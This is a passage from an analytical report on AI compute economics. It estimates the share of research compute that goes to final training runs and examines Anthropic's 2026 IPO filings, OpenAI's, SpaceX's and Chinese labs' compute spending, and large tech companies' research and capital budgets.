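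The price of a chip-hour is a larger source of uncertainty, because the calculation compares the cost of the final runs at an assumed price with what the company actually paid in total. If MiniMax paid $1.50 an hour instead of the middle value of about $2.10, the final runs' share would be 16%.

For OpenAI, the error may go the other way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 214,000, or 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending that year at $6.8 billion, including $1.8 billion for inference. That is about $3.60 per chip-hour, well above the $2 used for GPT-4.5. Older chips, storage and other services may explain some of the difference.

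If research used 74% of OpenAI's chips, the same as its share of the bill, GPT-4.5's 184 million chip-hours would have been 13% of the company's research compute instead of 7.4%. The run would have occupied about 40% of the research chips while it lasted, and all the final runs together would have taken about 17% of the year's total.

Final runs' share of spending can also differ from their share of the operations performed. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or set up the next test. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, then final runs that take 10% of the money account for 18% of the operations. Correcting the published figure for OpenAI for both price and utilisation triples it to about 30%, which is still a minority.

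### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All three estimates predate the models of 2026. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went into its largest run probably fell in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the company's spending on research compute at a projected $9 billion that year, up from about $5 billion. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which cost $370 million. If it also cost no more, it took at most about 4% of the 2025 total. But it may have cost more, because reinforcement learning is expensive per operation and GPT-5 probably relied on it more than GPT-4.5 did.

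Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, a figure Epoch AI treats as its research compute spending. The final run for Claude Opus 4, released that year, would have cost about $240 million, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its size. That is about 6% of the total, close to GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's research compute.

Anthropic spent more on research compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Using the company's prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research took most of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in those six months, and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. If the rest went to research, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on research compute.

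Individual runs may have used only a small share of research compute. Kaplan said in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $160 million, or less than 3% of six months' research compute. At 15% utilisation and $3 an hour, it costs $560 million, or about 9%. If Kaplan's figure covers only pre-training, the subject of the accompanying article, reinforcement learning would add to these costs.

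Claude Mythos Preview's training run may have taken a far larger share of its developer's research compute than the 7.4% estimated for GPT-4.5, but the evidence for the model's size is too weak to establish that. Speculative estimates of its size imply that the run cost $800 million to $1.6 billion. If Anthropic trained the model in 2025, the run would have taken 20% to 39% of that year's research compute. If the training took place in early 2026, when research spending was about $12 billion a year, it would have taken 7% to 13% of a year's research compute.

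Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how labs allocate compute, and the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. The data would have to cover a year or more to show how much compute goes into final runs, because a one-week snapshot, like the one from July 2026, could either include a large run that was using 40% of the research chips or miss it.

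### Whether the share is a law or a choice

Final runs could remain a small share of research compute. Developers need experiments partly because a failed large run wastes money and several months of work, but that can't explain why OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on other research in 2024, more than nine times the $480 million it spent on final runs. Even if every final run that year would have failed without testing, the tests would have saved $480 million plus the cost of the delay.

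Most of that money must have gone on finding better methods and data, or on attempts that failed. A successful method can improve many later models as well as the next one. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* suggests that the research for GPT-5 will probably inform GPT-6. A lab that expects to keep releasing models therefore has reason to spend more on research than any single run could justify. Some of a year's research also contributes to models released long afterwards, which a lag of one quarter does not account for.

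It is unclear from past trends whether experiments will keep their large share of research compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among methods that took significant resources, the compute needed to develop one doubled each year, while the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year. If both trends continue, developing a method will take less compute relative to a final run, and final runs will take a larger share of research compute unless developers work on many more methods at once.

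AI may cause them to do exactly that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the two inputs to research are labour, human or AI, and compute for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by only 46%, because researchers then have more ideas than they can test. Doubling compute as well doubles progress. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive with AI therefore has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. If it does so faster than it enlarges its final runs, their share of compute will fall. The exponents in this equation are assumptions, but Tadepalli's main conclusion does not depend on the equation.

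According to the catch-up argument, the share depends on whether a company is leading or following. A leading lab has to experiment to find out which ideas work. A follower can learn this from publications, rumours or researchers it hires, and can train on text produced by a leading model. It should therefore need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. If it needed no experiments, it could have matched OpenAI's 2024 models for about $480 million of compute instead of $5 billion.

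Followers sometimes catch up quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for OpenAI's earlier o1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Epoch AI thinks this may have yielded 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and guesses that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold.

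The filings only weakly support the argument that copying lets followers put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits the argument, but most of the difference from the other companies disappears if the Hailuo models are excluded. Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend several times as much on other research as on final runs. One reason may be that followers still have to test a known method on their own data to make it work. Small companies may also need a minimum number of experiments however small their final runs are, which would lower the share that goes to final runs and hide some of the benefit of copying.

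Copying also has limits that more testing can't remove. A follower can't start its run until the leader has released a model, and the leader can move further ahead during a three-month run. Leading labs can also copy their followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can narrow the gap but probably can't close it.

Within these limits, developers have considerable choice over how much compute goes into the final run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5's final run small because a larger one would have taken more time and compute when competition was strong. Developers can also rent out their chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting AI compute to those two companies. Customers are waiting for the capacity,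 so SpaceX gives up rent when it uses chips for its own experiments. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and warned engineers that wasting chips is a firing offence.

A lab that wanted a much larger training run could pause most of its other research for a few months, since many of the chips used for that research can also be used for the run. OpenAI may already have given GPT-4.5 about 40% of its research chips for four months. Pausing more research than that would leave the lab with fewer new methods to put into its next model.

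## What AI labs raise and spend in a year

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion from investors. It spent about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of the year, including $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, and by November it had signed contracts worth about $895 billion. The $18.8 billion is the closest of these figures to a budget that a training run has to fit within, though news reports have used all four as measures of what the company "spends on AI". The money raised built up over years and may not have been spent, total spending includes salaries and other costs, and most of the contracts cover future years.

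### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, with accounts up to the end of June, and added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls the prospectus the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. Auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the figures for 2026.

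The 2023 compute figure below comes from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and that year's revenue comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 2025 compute figure comes from Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Most of the rest comes from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Anthropic disclosed all the figures except the last column and the first-quarter compute cost, which are calculated from the disclosed figures.

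| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute and infrastructure per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $1.60 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | About $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

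In 2023, Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute for every dollar its customers paid. By the spring of 2026 it was spending less than half a dollar for every dollar they paid, even though its compute bill had grown enormously. The ratio rose again in the third quarter because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, about half of the quarter's total. The company writes that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts, according to the amendment quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Higher prices therefore explain part of the increase from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, so the amount of computing grew by less than the bill did.

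The timing of Anthropic's orders may explain why it had to pay that price. Strauss and O'Reilly report that the company usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. On that schedule, it would have ordered its compute for the third quarter of 2026 during the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue never exceeded $1.4 billion a quarter. Revenue then reached $17 billion a quarter, and a lab that grows this much faster than it planned has to rent whatever compute is available.

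Anthropic recorded $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter, of which 56% was for compute. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The remaining $5 billion to $6 billion was for staff and everything else.

Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of its spending. The net loss was $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, three times the company's total operating expenses. Of that loss, $94.3 billion came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed these lenders became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss, which excludes this increase, was $1.3 billion.

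### Training, inference and research expense

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense and does not separate training from inference. Sacra warns that comparing revenue with this expense does not give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, because the expense covers more than serving them. Anthropic also does not disclose how many tokens it processes or what each one costs, which outsiders could use to calculate the cost of inference and subtract it. The combined expense is also a poor substitute for research and development expense, because it includes inference and leaves out researchers' pay.

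Press reports put Anthropic's training spending in 2025 at $4.1 billion, and Epoch AI inferred another $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. These rough figures add up to $6.8 billion, about 7% less than the $7.33 billion in the prospectus, which is close given that they are based on projections from December 2025. The split suggests that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending that year.

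For the first half of 2026, Downing's estimate leaves more than two-thirds of the bill for research. The share spent on serving customers fell, which is strange because revenue grew 14-fold from a year earlier. Cheaper inference could explain some of the fall. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's own cloud bill excludes the compute used to run Claude on the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which Anthropic sells more than 40% of its output. Epoch AI thinks the compute used on such services would add about a quarter to Anthropic's total.

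If two-thirds of the bill went to research in the third quarter as well, research cost about $6.6 billion, or $26 billion at an annual rate. The real figure could easily be lower, because Anthropic may have rented much of the expensive short-term compute to keep up with customer demand.

### Money raised and cash held

Anthropic's funding has grown faster than its spending. It raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion. According to Parekh, financing of all kinds brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, $15.8 billion more than the two rounds announced that year. Notes and other instruments probably make up the difference. The prospectus gives the total raised to date as $141.1 billion, which is a better figure than Sacra's of about $125 billion because it comes from the company's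 accounts.

Most of this money remains unspent. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, more than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the small gap between the sums raised and held that the company "has spent very little money", which is true only of investors' money. Anthropic spent more than $16 billion on compute alone in the 18 months to June 2026, but customers' payments covered much of its costs, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026.

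Anthropic reported liquidity of $146.6 billion at the end of September, made up of about $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion it could borrow under a credit line. It earned $2.4 billion in interest over nine months, enough to pay for two $1 billion training runs.

Some share sales raise no money for the company. In February 2026, Anthropic arranged for employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares, and the money went to the employees. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares in its planned stock-market listing, at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Existing shareholders would sell another 24 million and receive the money from those. The new shares would raise $56 billion to $63 billion for the company before the banks' fees, enough to pay for about a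 year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending. The banks could buy up to 124 million more shares from the company, which would raise about another $9 billion.

None of these totals include loans that other companies take out to build for Anthropic. Epoch AI counted nearly $50 billion of such debt in August 2026.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The October prospectus contained the parts of Anthropic's purchase commitments but left the total blank. Readers who added up the parts got very different totals, presumably because they included different contracts. Kanchwala's headline gave $518 billion, Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion, and Parekh and Mowshowitz each got roughly $800 billion. The 2 November amendment stated the total as $895.4 billion, and a later version that month raised it to $900.9 billion.

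Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About $378 billion falls due from October 2027 to the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. That is about three times the annualized compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, which was $39 billion. Nearly all of the remaining $448 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year. Dividing the total evenly over two decades would therefore badly understate the amounts due in the late 2020s.

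Three suppliers account for much of the total. Anthropic has agreed to five-year equipment leases worth $161 billion with Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Google's TPUs, and to buy about $121.3 billion of services from Google's cloud division. Deals with SpaceX give it access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Some of these contracts are less binding than others. Under one SpaceX agreement, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

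The leases will also make Anthropic's yearly compute expense harder to interpret. Anthropic records the cost of cloud services as the capacity becomes available, but it increasingly leases equipment directly, and it accounts for those leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. Its expense in a given year could therefore differ considerably from the cash it pays out that year.

### OpenAI's compute spending

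OpenAI has published no prospectus, and its figures for the three years 2024 to 2026 come from different kinds of source.

| Year | Compute spending | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | Estimated by Epoch AI from press reports |
| 2025 | About $16 billion | Press reports |
| 2026 | About $50 billion | Plan, from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |

The 2025 figure of $16 billion is consistent with OpenAI's reported data-centre capacity, which grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts these capacities to the equivalent of 386,000 and 1.74 million H100s. If capacity grew at a steady rate, it averaged the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s over the year, or 7.9 billion chip-hours. OpenAI therefore paid about $2 per chip-hour, the usual price, compared with $3.60 in 2024. Either OpenAI got much better value as it moved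 to newer chips, or one of the two years' spending figures is inaccurate.

The $50 billion for 2026 is much less certain, because it is a plan that Brockman described under questioning and no report of actual spending has confirmed it. Plans in this industry go out of date quickly. In April 2026, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, Anthropic's was about $15 billion, and Anthropic had already spent more than that by the end of September.

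Research fell from about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute bill in 2024 to about half in 2025, as the cost of serving around a billion users grew. Half of the 2025 total of $16 billion is $8 billion, a little below the $9 billion that OpenAI had projected for research compute that year. If research also takes half in 2026, it would come to $25 billion. These totals exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, which might add a quarter, and at most half, to OpenAI's compute.

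OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). These run rates extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, so for a fast-growing company they are higher than revenue over the past 12 months. Even so, both are below OpenAI's compute spending for the same years, which was about $16 billion in 2025 and is planned to be $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was 58% of its revenue, so OpenAI depends much more than Anthropic on investors to pay for compute.

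OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a secondary source. That would pay for almost two and a half years of compute if OpenAI spent it on nothing else and its compute spending stopped growing after 2026.

### SpaceX's AI division and the Chinese developers

SpaceX's AI division, the former xAI, is harder to compare because it mostly uses data centres that SpaceX owns. Epoch AI estimates that the division had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, about a third of OpenAI's total and half of Anthropic's. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost $10.8 billion a year. This is a rough guide to the size of the division's resources, and SpaceX's actual spending could be quite different.

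The division has since given up some of that capacity. SpaceX now rents Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 alone, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each H100 equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is still paying a large premium.

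MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose research spending appears earlier, are at the low end of the range. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million in the first half of that year. A $1 billion run would have cost more than three times everything MiniMax spent in those nine months.

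MiniMax and Z.ai, unlike Anthropic, separate research compute from inference in their filings. MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and Z.ai spent $9 million. Research accounted for the rest of their compute spending, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. OpenAI also spent a larger share on research when it had fewer customers to serve. A small developer can put nearly all of its compute spending into research, but the total is still tiny by American standards.

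In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### How fast the bills are growing

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows by a factor of four a year at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts support the first estimate, as its compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to $7.33 billion in 2025, or by a factor of 4.1 a year. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or 3.9 times the 2025 figure.

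The rough tripling of OpenAI's spending each year depends more on the plan for 2026. Spending grew about 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, and will grow 3.1-fold in 2026 if it reaches $50 billion, which gives an average of 2.7-fold a year. If OpenAI spends only $40 billion in 2026, the average falls to 2.4-fold.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's but from a smaller base, so the gap can widen in dollars even as it narrows in percentage terms. OpenAI spent about $9 billion more than Anthropic on compute in 2025, and on these figures the difference will be about $21 billion in 2026. If both growth rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI after about two years.

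Anthropic has already signed contracts for much of its next year of spending growth. It spent about $21.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the 12 months to September 2026, and $69.8 billion of its commitments, 3.2 times as much, fall due in the following 12 months, before any new contracts. The comparison is inexact because lease payments do not exactly match the recorded expense. Quadrupling its spending would bring the total to $87 billion, about $17 billion more than those commitments.

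Spending and computing power grow at different rates. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025, while its bill rose 2.4 times. One reason is that newer chips do more work per dollar. Another is that chips installed in December count fully towards year-end capacity but add only a few weeks of cost to the year's bill. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending grew faster than its computing power because it paid extra for compute at short notice.

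### A $1 billion run against each lab's money

A $1 billion training run would probably match or exceed the cost of any run up to 2026. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over nine days at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI would do so in about a week under its 2026 plan. Both labs could pay for the run several times over, but it would strain their research budgets, where the final run has so far used a minority of the compute.

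The same run would have been a much bigger decision in 2025, when it would have taken 14% of Anthropic's compute spending for the year. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai could have paid for it without a new source of money. The table's figures for those two companies are scaled up to a full year from part of 2025.

| Lab | Measure | Amount | Status | Size of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Money raised to June 2026 | $141.1 billion | Disclosed | 0.7% |
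| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.3 billion | Disclosed | 14% |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 | About $29 billion | Disclosed to September, then assumed | 3.5% |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 times four | $67.8 billion | Calculated from disclosure | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | Money raised in March 2026 | $122 billion | Reported | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | Compute, 2025 | $16 billion | Reported | 6% |
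| OpenAI | Compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Plan, from testimony | 2% |
| OpenAI | Revenue, run rate in August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Reported by You and Bye | Under 2.5% |
| SpaceX's AI division | Compute at the end of 2025, at $2 per chip-hour | $10.8 billion a year | Calculated from an estimate | 9% |
| MiniMax | Compute, 2025 | $240 million | Calculated from disclosure | 4.2 times the amount |
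| MiniMax | Revenue, 2025 | $71 million | Calculated from disclosure | 14 times the amount |
| Z.ai | Compute, 2025 | $384 million | Calculated from disclosure | 2.6 times the amount |
| Z.ai | Revenue, 2025 | $54 million | Calculated from disclosure | 19 times the amount |

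## Research budgets and capital spending of the large technology companies

A $1 billion training run is a small expense for the largest technology companies. Alphabet reported $61.1 billion in research and development expenses in 2025, more than twice what Anthropic is likely to spend on compute in 2026. But much of these companies' research expense is employee pay, and some of the rest is depreciation on equipment bought in earlier years. Most of them spend even more on capital investment, including chips, though they use most of those chips for other work.

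### The figures for five companies

The table gives each company's revenue, research expense and capital expenditure for one financial year. Alphabet's figures come from its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), and Microsoft's from its published accounts for the year to June 2026. The figures for Amazon, Apple and Meta also come from company disclosures and are rounded to the nearest billion.

| Company | Year | Revenue | Research and development expense | Capital expenditure |
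|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | $402.8 billion | $61.1 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Amazon | 2025 | $717 billion | $109 billion, a broader category | $132 billion |
| Apple | Year to September 2025 | $416 billion | $35 billion | $13 billion |
| Meta | 2025 | $201 billion | $57 billion | $72 billion |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2026 | $331.8 billion | $35.6 billion | $115.9 billion |

Meta spends the largest share of its revenue on research, about 29%, compared with 15% at Alphabet, 11% at Microsoft and 8% at Apple. Apple is the only one of the five companies that spends more on research than on long-lived assets.

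Capital expenditure at Alphabet and Microsoft has grown to far exceed research expense. Alphabet spent about the same on each in 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure was $44.9 billion and its research expense was $18.2 billion, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Microsoft's ratio rose from 1.5 to 3.3 in two years. In the year to June 2026, its capital expenditure rose by 80% and its research expense by 9%.

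Both companies have since increased their capital expenditure again. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was 40% of its revenue and more than the cash its operations brought in. Alphabet plans to spend about $195 billion to $205 billion over the whole year, more than double the 2025 figure, and would need to spend $63 billion to $73 billion of that in the fourth quarter. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion in the third quarter, and the company expects more than $50 billion in the next, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

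### What research expense contains

Alphabet lists four main components of its research expense: depreciation, mostly on technical infrastructure; pay for engineers and technical staff; other infrastructure costs such as energy and network capacity; and fees for outside services. It does not publish the amount of each, but it does report how much pay and depreciation added to the total. Higher pay caused most of the recent growth, even though Alphabet was building data centres at a record rate. Research expense rose by $11.8 billion in 2025, with higher pay accounting for $6.9 billion of the increase and depreciation for $2.4 billion. In the first half of 2026, it was $7.9 billion higher than a year earlier, and pay accounted for $5.3 billion of that and depreciation for $1.1 billion.

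Part of that pay is in shares, and the company records their value as research expense although it hands over no cash. Share awards made up $4.2 billion of the $6.9 billion increase in research pay in 2025. Some of that came from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car subsidiary, where some pay depends on the estimated value of the business. This produced a $2.1 billion compensation charge in the fourth quarter, about as much as two $1 billion training runs, and most of it was recorded as research expense.

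Research expense also covers every product a company is working on. Apple's includes phones and computers, and Meta's includes headsets and glasses. None of the five companies publishes how much it spends on training AI models.

Alphabet reports one item that is a much better guide to what Google spends on developing models than its total research expense, which was $61.1 billion in 2025. The item consists of costs that Alphabet leaves out of the results of its business segments and describes as mainly shared AI research and development. These costs were $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024, and $11.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* explains that they include staff pay and the cost of using technical infrastructure to develop its general AI models. The item is an imprecise measure because it also includes costs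 such as corporate philanthropy and covers only "certain" shared AI research. A $10 billion run would have equaled 16% of Alphabet's research expense in 2025 but 60% of this narrower item. At the rate of the first half of 2026, about $22 billion a year, it would equal 45% of the item.

Microsoft counts the cost of developing software for sale as research expense until the product is technologically feasible, which it says generally happens shortly before release. It records costs after that point as an asset, which it then writes off under cost of revenue. Almost all of the cost of developing such software is therefore research expense. In the December 2025 quarter, Microsoft's operating expenses rose by only $840 million. The company named research spending on compute capacity and AI talent among the reasons, but write-downs in its gaming business also contributed.

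Amazon's income statement has no line called research and development. The nearest is "technology and infrastructure", which covers researchers and software developers but also the running of its online stores and the servers, data centres, rent and electricity behind its cloud business. Amazon's $109 billion, nearly twice Alphabet's figure, is therefore not comparable with the other four. Amazon includes the depreciation of servers it rents to cloud customers in this line, whereas Alphabet includes the equivalent in cost of revenue. If Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's chips, part of the cost appears in what many comparisons treat as Amazon's research budget, but none would appear in Alphabet's if it trained the same model on Google's chips.

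### How a run on owned chips enters the accounts

Suppose a company buys a $10 billion cluster in January, writes it off evenly over five years, and uses all of it for one training run from January to April. It then rents the cluster to cloud customers. Under the usual treatment, the purchase would appear like this:

| Where it appears | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, first year | $10 billion |
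| Research expense, first year (four months of depreciation) | $670 million |
| Cost of revenue, first year (eight months of depreciation) | $1.33 billion |
| Cost of revenue, the next four years | $8 billion |

Research expense would also include the electricity for the run and the pay of the people who worked on it. But less than 7% of the cluster's price is ever recorded as research expense, even though the run needed the whole cluster. A company that did the same at Amazon's scale and used Amazon's accounting would record all $10 billion as technology and infrastructure expense over the five years.

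Capital expenditure and research expense also differ in timing. Depreciation starts when equipment is ready for use, which Alphabet notes can be months or years after the purchase. A data centre under construction adds to capital expenditure but not to research expense, even if the company intends to train its next model there.

A company can't freely redirect its research budget to a training run. Much of Alphabet's $61.1 billion budget, for example, would be unavailable if its managers wanted to put $10 billion into a single run. The budget includes share awards, which involve no cash, and depreciation, which is the cost of equipment Alphabet has already paid for. Cutting salaries would free some cash, but Alphabet would lose researchers, some of whom it would need for the run. Spending on energy and outside services is more flexible, although part of the energy already powers other experiments.

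The managers could instead take chips away from other work. This barely changes total spending, because the chips lose value whoever uses them. The true cost is what the chips would otherwise have earned. If Google took them from cloud customers, it would give up roughly the rental price of the run. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), so a run that would rent for $1 billion would have cost Google about 3% of one quarter's cloud revenue. That estimate assumes the customers would come back afterwards and ignores any penalties for breaking their contracts.

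### What capital expenditure buys

Alphabet divides its capital expenditure into technical infrastructure (servers, network equipment, and data-centre land and buildings) and a much smaller category of offices. Microsoft gives a more useful split, between short-lived and long-lived assets. 陆 reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, or about $34 billion, went on short-lived assets, which leaves about $11 billion for buildings, land and other long-lived assets. The short-lived assets were mainly GPUs, the type of chip that does AI training, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors that also run ordinary websites and databases, so not all of the $34 billion was for AI. Some of the increase in spending came from higher memory and storage prices and bought no extra capacity.

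Capital expenditure measured as cash paid also leaves out some of the equipment a company obtains. Microsoft paid $115.9 billion in cash for capital expenditure in the year to June 2026, while the original cost of the property and equipment on its balance sheet rose by about $133 billion. Leases that work like purchases on credit, and unpaid bills, probably account for most of the $17 billion difference. Microsoft normally includes such leases in the capital expenditure it quotes each quarter, so comparing four times the quarterly figure of $45.2 billion with $115.9 billion would exaggerate the growth.

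Ordinary leases are another separate category. Alphabet's third-quarter filing included $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started, none of which was in capital expenditure (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The filing also included $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, up from $811.0 billion three months earlier. About a quarter of the earlier total was due within a year. These commitments cover video rights and electricity as well as chips and servers and, like Anthropic's contracts, are mostly for spending in future years.

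Google does not count some of the chips it pays for as capital expenditure, because it intends to sell them. It began recording revenue from complete TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's inventory, meaning goods it holds for sale and the parts for them, grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Rijo notes that Alphabet does not explain the increase, but TPU systems are the most likely reason. An estimate based on capital expenditure would therefore undercount the chips Google makes, though it would correctly exclude these from the chips Google can train on.

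Most of the capacity that the cloud companies build is for customers, and much of it is already under contract. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, brought in $33.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That is almost as much as Microsoft spent on research in the entire previous financial year. Business customers had signed contracts worth another $677 billion that Microsoft had not yet fulfilled, and Alphabet's equivalent backlog was $567.7 billion. A company with that many commitments can't turn its data centres over to a training run without letting customers down.

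Inference takes a growing amount of the computing capacity. Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that customers who connect their own software directly to its models were using more than 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. That is over 14 trillion tokens a day, excluding use of Gemini, Google's AI model, through its app or in search results.

A good deal of the large cloud companies' capital spending goes toward training runs by AI labs, which are among their customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at Amazon's site in Indiana at the end of 2025. Amazon paid for those chips, and Anthropic decides whether to use them for training or to serve its customers.

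### How Google and Meta divide their compute

Google and Meta are the most useful cases because they own many chips and also train leading models on them. Epoch AI estimated that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to install, about 4 million of those would have been in operation. Google's cloud business took around half of the company's compute in 2025, and Google expected it to take just over half in 2026.

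The other half does not all go to Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. Some of it runs systems that choose search results, videos and advertisements. On the other hand, the cloud half includes the compute that serves Gemini to business customers, which belongs with DeepMind if the aim is to compare it with OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind's total is therefore:

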